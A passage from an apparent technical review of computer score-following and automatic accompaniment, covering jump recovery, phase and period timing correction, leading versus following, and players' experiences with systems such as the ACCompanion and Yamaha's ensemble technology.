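In a separate test on recordings with simulated errors but no jumps, the program made so many false jumps at every setting above 10^−500 that it did worse than one that never jumped. A stricter setting of 10^−1000 did better than both the loosest setting and never jumping, partly because a program that searches the whole score can also recover from its own mistakes. So with a strict penalty, the program avoided most of the false jumps and missed only a few more of the real ones.

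Most of the remaining failures came from very short attempts, some lasting under five seconds, and from passages that resemble each other, such as the choruses of a song. Adjusting the penalty can't fix the second problem. Chiruthapudi, Štefunko and colleagues (2026), in *A Flexible Encoding Model for Non-Unique Note Alignments*, give the example of a player rehearsing a bar that appears identically as bar 1 and bar 9. They argue that both matches are valid, and propose extending an existing file format to record both. If the orchestra's part differs between the two bars, a live accompanist has to choose one, and the player's notes won't show which is right until the player's part diverges too.

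### Silence as a cue

Players who jump usually stop first. In the clarinet recordings, 59 of the 63 jumps came with a break longer than half a second. The player also made 21 long pauses and then continued, so about three-quarters of the long unwritten silences led to a jump. That makes silence good evidence that a jump may be coming, but a program that jumped after every silence would often be wrong. The recordings are of one person practicing, and the proportion would surely be much lower in a concert.

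Yang and colleagues designed CODA, which follows a performance on images of sheet music, to allow for a jump after a silence without assuming one. The program normally applies learned penalties for moving to another line or bar. When the sound stays below a set level for about 150 milliseconds, it enters what they call break mode, in which it freezes its reported position, removes the penalties, and considers every line on the page instead of the best three. When the sound returns, the penalties stay off for another 400 milliseconds so that the program can use the first new notes to find the place.

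They also trained the program on artificial jumps, each made by inserting a silence of 150 to 600 milliseconds and then continuing with music from elsewhere. They tested it on 131 jumps from the written repeats in 66 pieces and 84 random jumps in 28 other pieces.

| Follower | Mean recovery, written repeats | Mean recovery, random jumps | Recovered within 1 s, repeats / random |
|---|---|---|---|
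| CYOLO-SB | 4.31 s | 5.18 s | 12% / 8% |
| CODA without break mode | 2.63 s | 3.07 s | 29% / 23% |
| CODA with break mode | 0.72 s | 1.24 s | 78% / 64% |

Recovery here means finding the right line of music, which is easier than finding the right note. In the five seconds after a jump, the full program placed 82% of notes within one second of their true time when the jump was a written repeat, and 71% when it was random. An orchestra would need a far more exact position to join in again.

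Break mode also requires the program to detect that the player has stopped. A player who takes a written repeat in strict tempo leaves no silence to detect. In live accompaniment, the orchestra may still be playing through the loudspeakers when the soloist stops, and a microphone in the room would pick it up. Nakamura and colleagues recorded their clarinettist with a vibration microphone attached to the instrument, which would largely avoid this problem.

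### A runaway opening

The ACCompanion shows how badly a program can go wrong when it misreads a silence. One of its developers was practising a piano duet whose first part opens with a short chord, followed by a run of notes twice as fast. The program was supposed to play a similar run next, before the two played together. In the first trials it played at what the pianist called a "crazy fast tempo". Even when the pianist skipped to the place the program had reached, it didn't slow down enough for them to play together.

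After much trial and error, Cancino-Chacón and colleagues traced the problem to the opening chord and the gap after it. The program treated the gap as a pause, and the follower began matching notes where there were none. The tempo model then adjusted the speed to fit these false matches.

If the follower gets the player's position wrong, it can also get the tempo wrong. Suppose the player has moved half a beat into the piece in 0.3 seconds, so each beat lasts 0.6 seconds. If the follower places the player two beats in, it will calculate that each beat lasts 0.15 seconds, which makes the tempo four times too fast. Later in the piece, the program could weigh this result against earlier notes, but at the opening it has almost none.

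They solved the problem by cutting the chord. The pianist then started with the run, and the program responded well to small changes in timing and loudness. The fix was practical, but the player had to change the piece to suit the accompanist. A tempo model that allowed for pauses, as Eurydice's does, might have made the cut unnecessary.

### Following an error without correcting it

All of these systems allow for errors only to keep their place. When the violinist hits an A instead of an E, the program treats it as a wrong note, and the orchestra plays the chord that belongs with the E. The program doesn't stop, repeat the passage or point out the mistake. To correct the error, it would have to do one of these things, and it would then be deciding whether the violinist should carry on.

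A soloist on stage nearly always wants to carry on after a mistake, but a learner may not. A student who has misread an E as an E flat can practise the wrong note for weeks with an orchestra that never reacts to it. Timing errors may be worse, because a program that learns from rehearsals can learn them too. If the student always hesitates before a difficult change of hand position, Raphael's model will learn to predict a stretch there, and the orchestra will wait as if the hesitation were an expressive choice.

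Other programs do examine the errors. *RUMAA* (2025) combines mistake detection with an alignment that allows for repeats. *Make the Unhearable Visible* (2026) describes displays that stack repeated takes of a passage vertically. In one example, extra notes suggest that the player is pressing the strings too hard before picking them. In another, the later takes are more precise, but some notes still come slightly late. *Profy* (2026), which presents a piano practice tool, argues that marking notes right or wrong helps beginners but often leaves learners to work out which short passages need more practice.

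One reason to give such feedback after the student has finished playing is that the program can then use the whole recording, which makes it more accurate. When Nakamura and colleagues let their program do this, the share of notes it misplaced in practice recordings fell from 10.1% to 4.3% for the Debussy and from 8.7% to 1.9% for the Mussorgsky. A program that points out mistakes during the music would more often attribute its own errors to the player, and it would interrupt the playing. Help for a student who can't yet keep a steady beat, however, is only useful while the music is going on.

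## How closely should the accompanist follow?

Suppose the orchestra's chord sounds 40 milliseconds before the violinist's note, and the two parts next play together one beat later. How much of the gap should the program make up by then? The violinist heard the gap too and may already be hurrying to close it, so the program may not need to make up all 40 milliseconds, even though the accompanist is supposed to follow the soloist.

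### When both partners correct

Psychologists call this kind of adjustment phase correction. Each partner shifts the next note to reduce the last asynchrony and leaves the underlying tempo alone. Let Aₙ be the time from the accompanist's note to the player's, so that it is positive when the player is later. If the player corrects a share a of it and the accompanist a share b, the next asynchrony is

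Aₙ₊₁ = (1 − a − b) · Aₙ + eₙ

where e is new random variation in the partners' timing. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.25, a 40-millisecond asynchrony makes the player play the next note 20 milliseconds earlier and the accompanist play it 10 milliseconds later. That leaves 10 milliseconds, plus the noise.

The noise doesn't depend on the last asynchrony, so their variances add. Once the variance V has settled, it satisfies V = (1 − a − b)² · V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Solving for V gives

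V = σ² / [1 − (1 − a − b)²]

This is smallest when a + b = 1. If a + b is 0 or less, or 2 or more, the asynchronies never settle. The table shows the results for a player who corrects half of each asynchrony.

| Accompanist's share b | A 40 ms asynchrony over the next three notes, without noise | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 10, 5 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 10, 2.5, 0.6 | 1.07 |
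| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −20, 10, −5 | 1.33 |
| 1.4 | −36, 32, −29 | 5.26 |

An accompanist that corrects the whole timing gap keeps no better time with this player than one that ignores the player. Both partners adjust to close the same gap, so together they overcorrect, and a player who was late is now early. The best accompanist corrects only the part of the gap that the player leaves uncorrected. Full correction is right for a soloist who pays no attention to the orchestra.

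The table also shows that small mistakes in setting b raise the variance only slightly. Setting b to 0.25 instead of 0.5 raises it by 7%, while setting b to 1.4 makes it five times as large.

In the earlier worked example of Raphael's tempo model, a note that came 80 milliseconds late moved the next prediction by the full 80 milliseconds, which corresponds to b = 1. When the model also counted the orchestra's own chord as evidence, the shift fell to about 50 milliseconds, or a b of roughly 0.6. Counting the chord makes the program slightly less responsive, but it would bring the program close to the best setting for a player who corrects half.

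### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that every random deviation lasts until somebody corrects it. That is true if the player's inner clock runs 10 milliseconds long on one beat, because all the later notes then come 10 milliseconds late. But sometimes the clock is right and a finger simply lands late. The next note would have been on time anyway, so an accompanist that corrects for this motor noise shifts its own note for no reason. If the clock has variance σ_T², the motor noise has variance σ_M², and g is the total correction a + b, the variance of the asynchronies becomes

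V = (σ_T² + 2g · σ_M²) / [g(2 − g)]

The best total is now below 1. It is 0.87 with standard deviations of 12 milliseconds for the clock and 5 milliseconds for the motor noise, the values Repp and Keller (2008) used in *Sensorimotor synchronization with adaptively timed sequences* to simulate people tapping along with a computer.

A machine can also misjudge when the player's note began, which is another reason for it to correct less. Suppose its listening errors are as large as the random variation in the simple model, and the player again corrects half. The variance is then (1 + b²) · σ² / [1 − (0.5 − b)²], which is smallest when b is about 0.27. This accompanist should therefore correct about a quarter of what it measures, instead of half.

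Other omissions are harder to fix with a formula. The model leaves out tempo changes, rests and long notes. It also counts every asynchrony as an error, although a soloist may like to play slightly ahead, as Beauregard did.

### Tapping with an adaptive metronome

Repp and Keller tested the model on six musically trained people, one of whom was Repp. The participants tapped a finger in time with tones about half a second apart. After each tap, the computer moved its next tone toward the tapper by a fixed share of the time between the tap and the tone. The researchers tried eleven shares from 0 to 1, with ten trials of 40 tones at each.

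The asynchronies varied least when the computer corrected about 44%. Above roughly that level, early and late taps tended to alternate, as in the lower rows of the table. Simulated tappers who corrected about 42% reproduced the results well, and the two shares add up to nearly the predicted 0.87. However, the variability changed only slightly with the computer's setting, and the setting's overall effect fell just short of statistical significance.

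The best setting also varied between people. By the most credible of Repp and Keller's estimates, it ranged from 0.33 for one tapper to 0.62 for another. Since small errors in the setting have little effect, a designer could probably use a middle value for all six tappers.

Repp and Keller concluded that the tappers kept their own correction fixed as long as the computer cooperated. In a second experiment, the computer instead moved each tone away from the tapper's expected next tap. All six tappers still stayed in time, though their taps were more variable, and the simulations suggest that they did this by correcting more strongly and adjusting their tempo. Low asynchronies are therefore not enough to show that an accompanist is following well, because the player may be making the corrections.

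Fairhurst, Janata and Keller (2013), in *Being and feeling in sync with an adaptive virtual partner*, gave people a similar task in a brain scanner, with a virtual partner that corrected 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of each asynchrony. Compared with no correction, synchronisation was better at 25 and 50% and worse at 75 and 100%. Right prefrontal areas associated with deliberate control were also more active with the overly adaptive partner, which is consistent with the task requiring more effort.

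Close following did worse here than the model predicts. With Repp and Keller's noise figures and a tapper who corrects 42%, the model predicts that a partner that corrects everything will do slightly worse than one that corrects nothing, but that a partner that corrects 75% will do better. The 75% partner does worse than one that corrects nothing only if the tapper corrects just over half. Either Fairhurst and colleagues' participants corrected more strongly, or an overactive partner disturbs people in some way that the model doesn't include.

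Fink, Alexander and Janata (2022), in *The Groove Enhancement Machine (GEM)*, repeated the experiment with single tappers and extended it to groups of four, for whom the metronome corrected a share of the group's average asynchrony. Single tappers again benefited from 25 to 50% correction, and groups from 35%. At 70 or 100% correction, groups still did better than with an ordinary metronome if they could hear their own taps. When they couldn't, they did only slightly better than without correction. Averaging may partly explain why groups tolerated stronger correction, because one person's slip moves the average of four people by only a quarter as much.

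These experiments used a steady beat. *Intentionality of a co-actor influences sensorimotor synchronisation with a virtual partner* comes closer to music, because its virtual partner changed tempo as it went. The paper reports that people synchronised better with a moderately adaptive partner than with a slightly adaptive one. Whether people believed they were tapping with a person or a computer also affected synchronisation, but the effect depended on how adaptive the partner was and on which partner they preferred.

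In *Virtual Partners Improve Synchronization in Human-Machine Trios* (2025), Van Kerrebroeck, Wanderley and colleagues put 48 musically trained adults into pairs and gave each pair a third partner, either a person working with the researchers or a computer model. The trios were steadier and more accurate with the computer. This supports using adaptive partners, but it doesn't show that the computer corrected its timing by a better amount than the person did, because a program can also help by adding less random variation of its own.

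### From fingertips to string quartets

*Optimal feedback correction in string quartet synchronization* (Wing, Endo and colleagues, 2014) extended the model to larger groups. If each of N players corrects a share α of the asynchrony with every other player, the gap between any two of them shrinks to (1 − Nα) of its size at the next note, because moving toward the rest of the group also brings the two closer together. The best α is therefore 1/N, which is a half for two players, as before, and a quarter for a quartet.

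Wing and colleagues asked two professional quartets to play a 48-note passage of Haydn 15 times, varying the expression each time without discussing it. The average correction was 0.185 in one quartet and 0.227 in the other. Both are reliably below 0.25, and the researchers suggest motor noise as the reason. If everyone in the first quartet had corrected by 0.185, 26% of each asynchrony would have carried over to the next note, but the variance would have been only 7% above the minimum.

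The quartets corrected by similar amounts on average, but differed in how much the lead violinist corrected. In the first, the lead violinist corrected by 0.113 and the others by 0.208, so the others mostly followed the melody. In the second, the lead violinist corrected as much as everyone else.

The part a musician plays also doesn't always show who is following whom. *Synchronization and leadership in string quartet performance* (Timmers, Endo and colleagues, 2014) studied repeated performances of another Haydn passage and found that the viola's timing depended on the first violin's, while the first violin's depended on the cello's. Yet when the players described what their colleagues were doing, they tended to give the conventional answer that the first violin was leading.

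These studies support the model's general form, but they leave most of the timing unexplained. In the two quartets, phase correction accounted for 34% and 14% of the variance in the asynchronies. The same fitting procedure still accounted for 10% and 4% after the researchers shuffled the notes into random order, so the real contribution of phase correction is probably smaller than 34% and 14%.

In *Phase correction in violin ensemble performance*, Li, Ward and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to accompaniment. Nine amateur violinists each played the Haydn melody with a duo they heard over headphones but couldn't see. The second violin was always recorded, while the first violin, which played the same melody as the participant, was sometimes live and sometimes recorded. Each participant played the passage 40 times.

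Li and colleagues expected the participants to correct more when both partners were recorded, since a recording can't adapt, but the participants didn't. Their average correction toward each partner was 0.20, while the predicted optimum was 0.5 with a live partner and 1 with two recordings. Because the two partners were roughly together, the participants corrected about 40% of their distance from the duo as a whole, close to the 42% in Repp and Keller's tapping experiment.

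One possible reason is that the participants often couldn't tell whether the first violin was live or recorded. They were right in only 60.5% of trials, where guessing would have given about 50%. An accompanist that corrects too little therefore can't rely on the player to notice and compensate.

Tapping seems a reasonable guide to how strongly people correct when the notes are even and everyone plays together. Both Haydn studies used a passage chosen for those features, and Li and colleagues asked the duo to play like a metronome. When the second violin played a cross-rhythm against a live first violin, eight of the nine participants corrected less toward the second violin. Real accompaniments are full of cross-rhythms and places where only one part has a note.

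Even in tapping, people don't always correct by the same amount. Repp, London and Keller found in *Phase correction in sensorimotor synchronization with nonisochronous sequences* that people corrected more when the beats were 600 milliseconds apart than when they were 400 apart. If a violinist also corrects more in slow music, the program should correct less there. So the experiments give good evidence that an accompanist should correct only part of each asynchrony, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

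### Shifting one note or changing the tempo

Phase correction alone can't follow a player who has adopted a new tempo. For that the accompanist needs period correction, which changes the beat period itself. van der Steen and Keller (2013), in *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization*, combine the two. With t for the time of the accompanist's note, T for its beat period, and α and β for the shares of phase and period correction, the adaptation part of their model is

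tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + Tₙ + (α + β) · Aₙ

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + β · Aₙ

Two accompanists both start with a beat of 500 milliseconds. The first has α = 0.5 and no period correction (β = 0), and the second has α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. Both respond to a late note by delaying their next one by half the asynchrony, but the second also keeps part of the added length in later beats. The player, who doesn't adjust to either accompanist, lengthens a single beat to 540 milliseconds and then returns to 500 in one case, and stays at 540 in the other.

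| Player | Accompanist | Asynchrony on beats 1 to 6 (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches one beat | Phase correction only | 40, 20, 10, 5, 3, 1 |
| Stretches one beat | Phase and period correction | 40, 20, 2, −11, −18, −19 |
| Adopts a slower tempo | Phase correction only | 40, 60, 70, 75, 78, 79 |
| Adopts a slower tempo | Phase and period correction | 40, 60, 62, 51, 33, 14 |

After a single stretch, the accompanist with period correction is soon playing 19 milliseconds behind the player. After a real change of tempo, it gets back in time with the player, while the accompanist without period correction stays about 80 milliseconds ahead for as long as the new tempo lasts. Choosing β therefore means deciding, as before, whether to treat a late note as a stretch or a new tempo.

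People also have less control over phase correction than over period correction. Van der Steen and Keller report that phase correction is automatic and doesn't require the person to notice the timing error. People can weaken it on purpose, but they can't switch it off. Period correction takes attention and usually follows a tempo change that the person has noticed. A soloist can therefore decide not to adopt the orchestra's tempo, but a badly timed chord will still pull the soloist's next note slightly toward it, a small override that the soloist may never notice.

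Both corrections respond to an asynchrony that has already happened. The anticipation part of ADAM predicts the next interval by fitting a curve to the player's recent intervals and extending it. If the last three beats lasted 500, 520 and 540 milliseconds, it predicts 560 for the next, and the accompanist can time its note to match. When a beat gradually changes speed, some people tapping along mostly reproduce the interval they have just heard, while others adjust in advance. Those with more musical experience tend to anticipate more.

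The "adaptation and anticipation" model in the earlier comparison of tempo models is a variant of ADAM that doesn't extend the trend of recent beats, so we can infer little about the curve-fitting version from its result there.

### Different amounts in different places

All these models keep the shares α and β fixed throughout a piece. The network in Maezawa's 2024 paper predicts them from the surrounding notes, so they change with the place in the score. It also predicts how large the clock and motor noise will be there. The rest of the model is still a linear correction model, so a musician or engineer can read the predicted values and change them by hand.

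The case for doing this comes partly from four recordings of a Mendelssohn piece arranged for two pianists. The strength of correction rose and fell in much the same places each time. In one pair of passages the two parts exchange roles, and the pattern of correction followed the roles. The pattern also recurred when similar music returned in another key. If a pianist corrects a lot while playing an accompanying figure and very little while playing the tune, a single average will be too low for the first and too high for the second.

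For α, most of the network's advantage over a single fixed value came from using the score at all. A linear formula given the same information had an average error of 0.069 on new pieces, compared with 0.067 for the network and 0.075 for the fixed value.

The method also locates changes in correction only approximately. A single asynchrony can't show how strongly someone is correcting, so Maezawa estimated the strength at each point from the asynchrony there and ten of its neighbours, then smoothed the results. The network therefore learned more about how correction varies between passages than between notes.

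These values also may not transfer from a human duo to a machine, because they describe how one pianist responded to another who was also responding. In the simple model, the right amount of correction for the accompanist depends on how much its partner corrects, and a player may respond differently to a machine. Maezawa tested how well the network predicted the pianists' corrections, but not whether those corrections suited a new player. Maezawa does recommend keeping α between 0 and 1, the range in which human players behave consistently.

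### Two followers and no anchor

Period correction introduces a risk that the asynchronies don't reveal. Suppose that both partners adjust their tempo to each other. Let P be the player's beat period and Q the accompanist's. When the player's note comes later by A, the player shortens P by c · A and the accompanist lengthens Q by d · A. This brings the two tempos together, but it leaves one combination of them unchanged:

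d(P − cA) + c(Q + dA) = dP + cQ

The partners therefore settle on a weighted average of their two tempos, and their corrections do not restore that average if something else moves it. When c is zero, the average is the player's own tempo, so the player anchors the pair. If both partners follow, the tempo can drift even while they stay perfectly together.

In their third experiment, Repp and Keller had the computer use period correction, so the tappers had to hold the tempo themselves. Four of the six tapped steadily and let the computer follow, and their asynchronies averaged close to zero. The other two had missed or disregarded the instruction to keep the original tempo. Their tempo drifted a long way, generally slowing down, and Repp and Keller left their data out of the analysis. Two people are too few to show how common this is, but these two most resemble a player who expects the accompanist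 to keep the beat.

People tapping with each other have the same trouble. Fink and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs kept the tempo worst when they could hear one another. Chauvigné, Belyk and Brown (2018) report in *Taking two to tango* that some people in Fairhurst and colleagues' study prioritized a stable tempo, while others prioritized staying with the virtual partner. An accompanist that only follows is safe with the first group but risky with the second.

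Cancino-Chacón and colleagues encountered this problem with their piano accompaniment program, the ACCompanion. It would infer, sometimes wrongly, that the player was slowing down, and slow down in response. The player then slowed to stay with it, which gave the program real evidence of slowing, so it slowed down again. They describe the program as "biased towards following" and point out that a human accompanist would instead try to keep the tempo stable.

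In the linear model, this spiral requires repeated wrong inferences. If the accompanist wrongly lengthens its beat by 40 milliseconds just once and both partners adjust their tempo equally, they settle on a beat 20 milliseconds longer and slow no further. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues don't identify the source of the slowing in their case. It could come from a player who often lingers on single notes, if the program treats each of them as a new tempo.

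An uncorrected delay would have the same effect. Suppose the program registers every note 30 milliseconds late, and both partners change their beat period by 20% of the asynchrony they perceive. Each beat is then 3 milliseconds longer than the last. Starting from 120 beats per minute, the pair would slow to just over 100 after 30 beats. Phase correction would keep them close together but would not stop the slowing. The clappers who heard each other late slowed down in much the same way.

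Cancino-Chacón and colleagues propose modeling the feedback loop between the program and the player as a fourth task, in addition to Dannenberg's original three. When the program detects that the player is slowing down, it would have to estimate how far its own last few notes caused the change. They also suggest using the long-term structure of the piece.

A cruder remedy is to pull the accompanist's beat period back toward a reference tempo, perhaps from a rehearsal. In the example with the delay, if the period moved a tenth of the way back on every beat, it would stop lengthening at about 0.57 seconds. But the pull would also resist a slower tempo the soloist had chosen. If the soloist moved from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds per beat and kept to it, an accompanist with this pull and the second set of corrections in the table would play about 43 milliseconds early on every beat.

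## When should the accompanist lead, and do players feel in control?

An accompanist that keeps drifting back toward a reference tempo is leading a little, because the player must either go along with it or pull against it. In a concerto this is usually a fault, since the soloist's timing should take priority. But Raphael describes two other settings in which an accompanist needs to do more than follow.

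### Lessons and operas

Children in Indiana University's string programme start at age five and play with a pianist from their first year. The pianist follows the child, but also teaches by keeping good rhythm, holding a steady tempo where the music needs one, and introducing musical ideas. Raphael considers this in a sense the hardest accompaniment problem in classical music, because the accompanist has to know more than the soloist. Several commercial programs offer a crude substitute, a rather rigid accompaniment that barely responds to the player. This steadies a child who rushes, but it ignores the child's musical ideas along with the mistakes. In 2010, Raphael called the problem of building a program that leads and follows when appropriate "almost completely untouched".

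Raphael's program once stood in for the pianist at an opera rehearsal, and Raphael calls the result the "nadir" of its performance.

The program did badly there because it has no musical taste of its own and has to learn from the soloist. This works only if the soloist plays well and the program can follow closely enough to pick up the soloist's habits. A five-year-old can't teach it how a steady accompaniment should go. In opera, the orchestra sometimes has to shape a passage independently of the singers, or even against them. Raphael concludes that both settings need an accompanist with "independent musical knowledge and goals".

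An accompanist that leads can also help players who need no teaching. It can keep the tempo from dragging more and more as each partner slows to stay with the other, and it gives the player something to follow when the accompaniment has the tune. Human ensembles seldom have one fixed leader. *Interpersonal predictive coding in piano duets* (Zhang, Yu and Liang, 2026) reviews a study of drum ensembles in which every player influenced the others, but to different degrees. In simulations, that arrangement could outperform both equal influence and a single rigid leader.

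The main argument against leading is that the program may have no interpretation of its own to lead toward. Raphael wrote in 2010 that computers were comparatively weak at musical interpretation, and that nobody could derive an interpretation directly from the notes. A musician first decides what a passage means, such as that a phrase is closing or the music is building toward an arrival, and then slows down or gets louder to match. A program that skips this step can still lead, but only toward a steady beat or somebody else's recorded interpretation.

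Another objection is that a player may follow a leading machine without agreeing with it. In Cheung and Lin's (2026) *Humanoid Musical Robots as Experimental Interfaces for Music-Evoked Emotion*, people tapped their feet to a six-note melody that a robot played on the saxophone, while a camera tracked their movements. In one condition the robot adjusted to each person's tempo, and in another it changed its own tempo to guide them toward 60 or 120 beats per minute. Cheung and Lin report that the robot could do both, but they show the tapping of only one representative participant, and nobody rated how it felt. The participants were also supposed to tap along, so they had no tempo of their own to keep. A soloist might resist, but the program would have trouble distinguishing a soloist who gave in from one who agreed.

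### Yamaha's two tempos

*Automatic Music Accompaniment Based on Audio-Visual Score Following* (Maezawa and Yamamoto, 2016) describes a system that can move between following and leading during a piece. The system appears as MuEns in Yamaha's *Publications*. It keeps two running estimates of the position in the music and the tempo. One comes from the score follower and describes the human players, and the other describes how the machine would play its own part.

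The machine's version has a planned tempo for each point in the piece. Whenever either side plays a note, its current tempo moves part of the way back toward the plan:

machine's new tempo = (1 − β) · machine's old tempo + β · planned tempo

There is also some random variation, which the formula leaves out. If the machine's tempo has slipped to 110 beats per minute, the plan says 120, and β is 0.2, the next value is 112. This is the same kind of pull toward a reference tempo that would make an accompanist resist a soloist. In Yamaha's system, though, it acts only on the machine's version. A separate weight, γ (gamma), then sets how much that version counts:

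position played = γ · machine's position + (1 − γ) · humans' position

tempo played = γ · machine's tempo + (1 − γ) · humans' tempo

Suppose a violinist has reached beat 20 and slowed to 100 beats per minute, while the machine's own version is at beat 20.2 and still going at 120. Both parts have a chord on beat 22, which the violinist will reach in 1.2 seconds. If no further notes changed the estimates, the machine would play its chord at these times:

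| Weight on the machine's version (γ) | Tempo played (beats per minute) | Time until the chord | How early the chord is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.20 s | 0 ms |
| 0.25 | 105 | 1.11 s | 86 ms |
| 0.5 | 110 | 1.04 s | 164 ms |
| 1 | 120 | 0.90 s | 300 ms |

The machine only follows the violinist when γ is 0 and ignores the violinist when γ is 1. Even with γ at 0.25, the chord comes 86 milliseconds early, more than twice the usual gap between two human players. That would be a bad mistake in a concerto, but if the piano has the melody, the violinist may be listening for the piano's tempo and speed up to match it.

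The choice of γ therefore matters a great deal, and it has to change with the music. Maezawa and Yamamoto adjust it according to how much the humans or the machine should lead at each point, but their short paper gives no rule for working this out. Yamaha says its technology learns from recordings of people playing together when to lead and when to follow, and Maezawa's later neural network is based on the same idea. Such training can't show whether the current player wants to lead at a given point.

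### Nodding in both directions

Yamaha's system uses cameras in front of the musicians to detect the gestures they use to start together after a long silence. It looks for large vertical movements and treats an upward movement above a set threshold as the start of a cue. Someone marks the places in the score where the players are likely to give a cue before the performance. When the program detects one, it gives zero probability to the stretch of score just before the marked place, so the follower can't remain stuck there until it detects a sound.

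The machine also cues the players with a nodding animation, which appears on a screen at marked points in its part. Maezawa and Yamamoto consider this useful when the machine is leading and is about to change the timing, such as by lengthening a note for emphasis. Without a warning, the players would discover the longer note only by playing the next one too early.

People do seem to use a machine's signals in this way. In *Human-Robot Cooperative Piano Playing with Learning-Based Real-Time Music Accompaniment* (2024), blocking either the sight or the sound of a robot pianist affected the timing of the person playing with it.

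The only figure Maezawa and Yamamoto report is a precision of 96% for the score follower on recorded chamber music, using sound alone. Their evidence for the cameras, the nodding and the choice of γ comes from a concert.

In the 2016 concert that re-created Richter's playing, a computer-controlled piano played two movements of Schubert's "Trout" Quintet with the Berlin Philharmonic's Scharoun Ensemble. According to Yamaha's *Making the Impossible Possible* (2017), the musicians rehearsed with the piano up to the day of the performance, and the shadow of an imaginary pianist on the stage gave them a visual cue. Peter Riegelbauer, a member of the ensemble, said afterwards, "I enjoyed this challenging joint performance." The concert shows that professionals could get through a demanding performance with the system. But Yamaha chose the quotation for its own publicity, and it doesn't show whether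 the players felt they were shaping the tempo or fitting in with the piano.

### A piano that waits

Yamaha has also used its ensemble technology for people who can't play all the notes of a piece. The Daredemo Piano ("anybody's piano") began with Kiwa Usami, a high-school student with cerebral palsy who wanted to play a Chopin nocturne and practised the melody with one finger. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's article *The "Daredemo Piano (The Auto-Accompanied Piano)"* (2022), the player plays the melody, and the piano adds the accompaniment and operates the pedals. It speeds up when the player does, stops if the player stumbles, and resumes from the same place. The developers found the pedals especially difficult because the sound had to be good wherever the melody stopped.

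On 21 December 2023, Usami, Hiroko Higashino and Yurina Furukawa played the instrument in a performance of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony at Suntory Hall in Tokyo. Yamaha's *The Joyful Piano* lists a full orchestra (the Yokohama Sinfonietta) and a professional chorus among the performers. Furukawa, who was ten and has a rare muscle condition, played from a bed, pressing the keys with the back of her right hand.

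A player can feel pressured by this piano even though it seems to leave the timing entirely to them, since nothing happens until they press a key. Higashino told a reporter, in NDTV's *AI-Powered Piano Allows Specially-Abled Musicians To Play Beethoven* (2023), that after a missed key or a slower passage "I feel the pressure from the piano to go on". The piano also stops if the player hits wrong notes. The player can therefore choose the timing but not the notes, and silence in front of an audience adds pressure to find the right one.

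Higashino didn't object to the help itself. She was born with three fingers on her right hand, and she said the added notes let her recreate Beethoven's harmony more faithfully. The piano plays notes she never pressed, but they belong to the piece she chose, so it isn't obviously overriding her. JST reports that about 1,500 people had tried the instrument in workshops by 2022 and quotes several who enjoyed it. Neither article describes a systematic survey or gives anyone's view of playing with a human helper instead.

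### What players say about being followed

The most detailed accounts of playing with a score-following accompanist come from people who built one. Instead of a user study, Cancino-Chacón and colleagues published statements from three of the paper's authors, two of them professionally trained pianists, about playing with their system, the ACCompanion.

One player, the program's main developer, had played with it the most and found it rewarding at its best. In a Brahms dance, the program slowed down with the pianist for a held note and then carried on in time. At such moments the developer could almost forget that the partner was artificial.

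Another was the pianist whose duet had begun with the runaway tempo. Even with that problem solved, the program seemed to react more than it took the initiative, like a person with little experience playing in a group.

The third pianist found the experience stressful. At the start of a piece, this pianist would play the first note and hope that the program would join in at the right speed, which it almost always did. For the rest of the piece, the pianist kept "tricking it into speeding up or slowing down" and testing how much change it could handle. Some of this may have been unnecessary, but the pianist didn't trust the program enough to stop. The pianist called the resulting playing unrelaxed and unnatural throughout.

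This pianist had enough influence over the accompaniment, but steering it took attention that should have gone into the music. The pianist wanted a partner that could "sense when I struggle and support me", which would mean taking some of the lead at those moments.

Three authors are a small and unusual sample. They knew the program's weaknesses, which may have made them more anxious than an ordinary player, and they had reasons to want it to succeed. Members of the public played simple melodies with the ACCompanion at demonstrations, but the paper doesn't include their opinions of it.

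In *Performer Interviews*, Bang, Kwon and Nam (2025) report the views of two pianists who performed their piece *Dialogue in Resonance*. A computer transcribes what the pianist plays, and a second, automatic piano repeats or transforms it after a delay. One pianist said this gave "a stronger sense of autonomy" than an ordinary piano duo, because the pianist led and the machine responded. But the same pianist had to stay constantly alert because the responses were unpredictable, and found them disruptive when their tempo or character strayed too far from what the pianist had set up.

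The other pianist was also constantly aware of the machine, but enjoyed it and said the interaction was sometimes smoother than with another person. This pianist treated possible glitches as chance elements of the music. Delays that made coordination difficult in rehearsal seemed acceptable in a modern piece without traditional harmony. The same behaviour would probably be much harder to enjoy in a Mozart sonata, where each chord has one right moment.

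Two human operators controlled things like the volume, pedal and delay of the machine in these interviews, and one of them could decide whether it played at all. The pianists said they were hardly aware of the operators while they played. At one point a pianist held a note longer than expected and an operator started recording too soon, which left a silence. The pianist noticed and repeated the phrase. So some of the responsiveness the pianists praised came from people, and the pianists compensated for some of the errors.

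Players can mean different things by "in control." *Navigating relational agency in AI feedback musicianship* (2026) records discussions between two performers who played experimental AI instruments. One felt in control when the sound was stable, and the other when it was changing. Their views also shifted between performances, and a single rating of control would have hidden these differences.

### A blind comparison with a human partner

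None of these accounts compares the machine with a human accompanist under the same conditions. Armstrong, Hung and colleagues (2024) came closer in *Real-Time Piano Accompaniment Model Trained on and Evaluated According to Human Ensemble*. They trained a program on 120 recordings of people playing along with a partner, aiming for human-like timing instead of perfect synchrony. Twelve participants then played one part of a piece on a keyboard while either the program or a hidden experimenter played the other. The experimenter moved the keys in both cases, but their keyboard was disconnected when the program was playing. After each performance, the participant guessed which of the two had played.

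| Piece | Average asynchrony with the program | Average asynchrony with the human | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozart, theme | 66 ms | 87 ms | 64% |
| Mozart, variation | 42 ms | 51 ms | 79% |
| Bach/Gounod, "Ave Maria" | 25 ms | 48 ms | 33% |

Overall, 59% of the 83 guesses were right, which is not reliably better than chance. Participants did well on the Mozart variation, in which the partner played a busy accompaniment. They were wrong two times out of three on the "Ave Maria", in which they played the accompaniment and the partner played the slow melody. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that participants expected a machine to sound mechanical, and this melody didn't.

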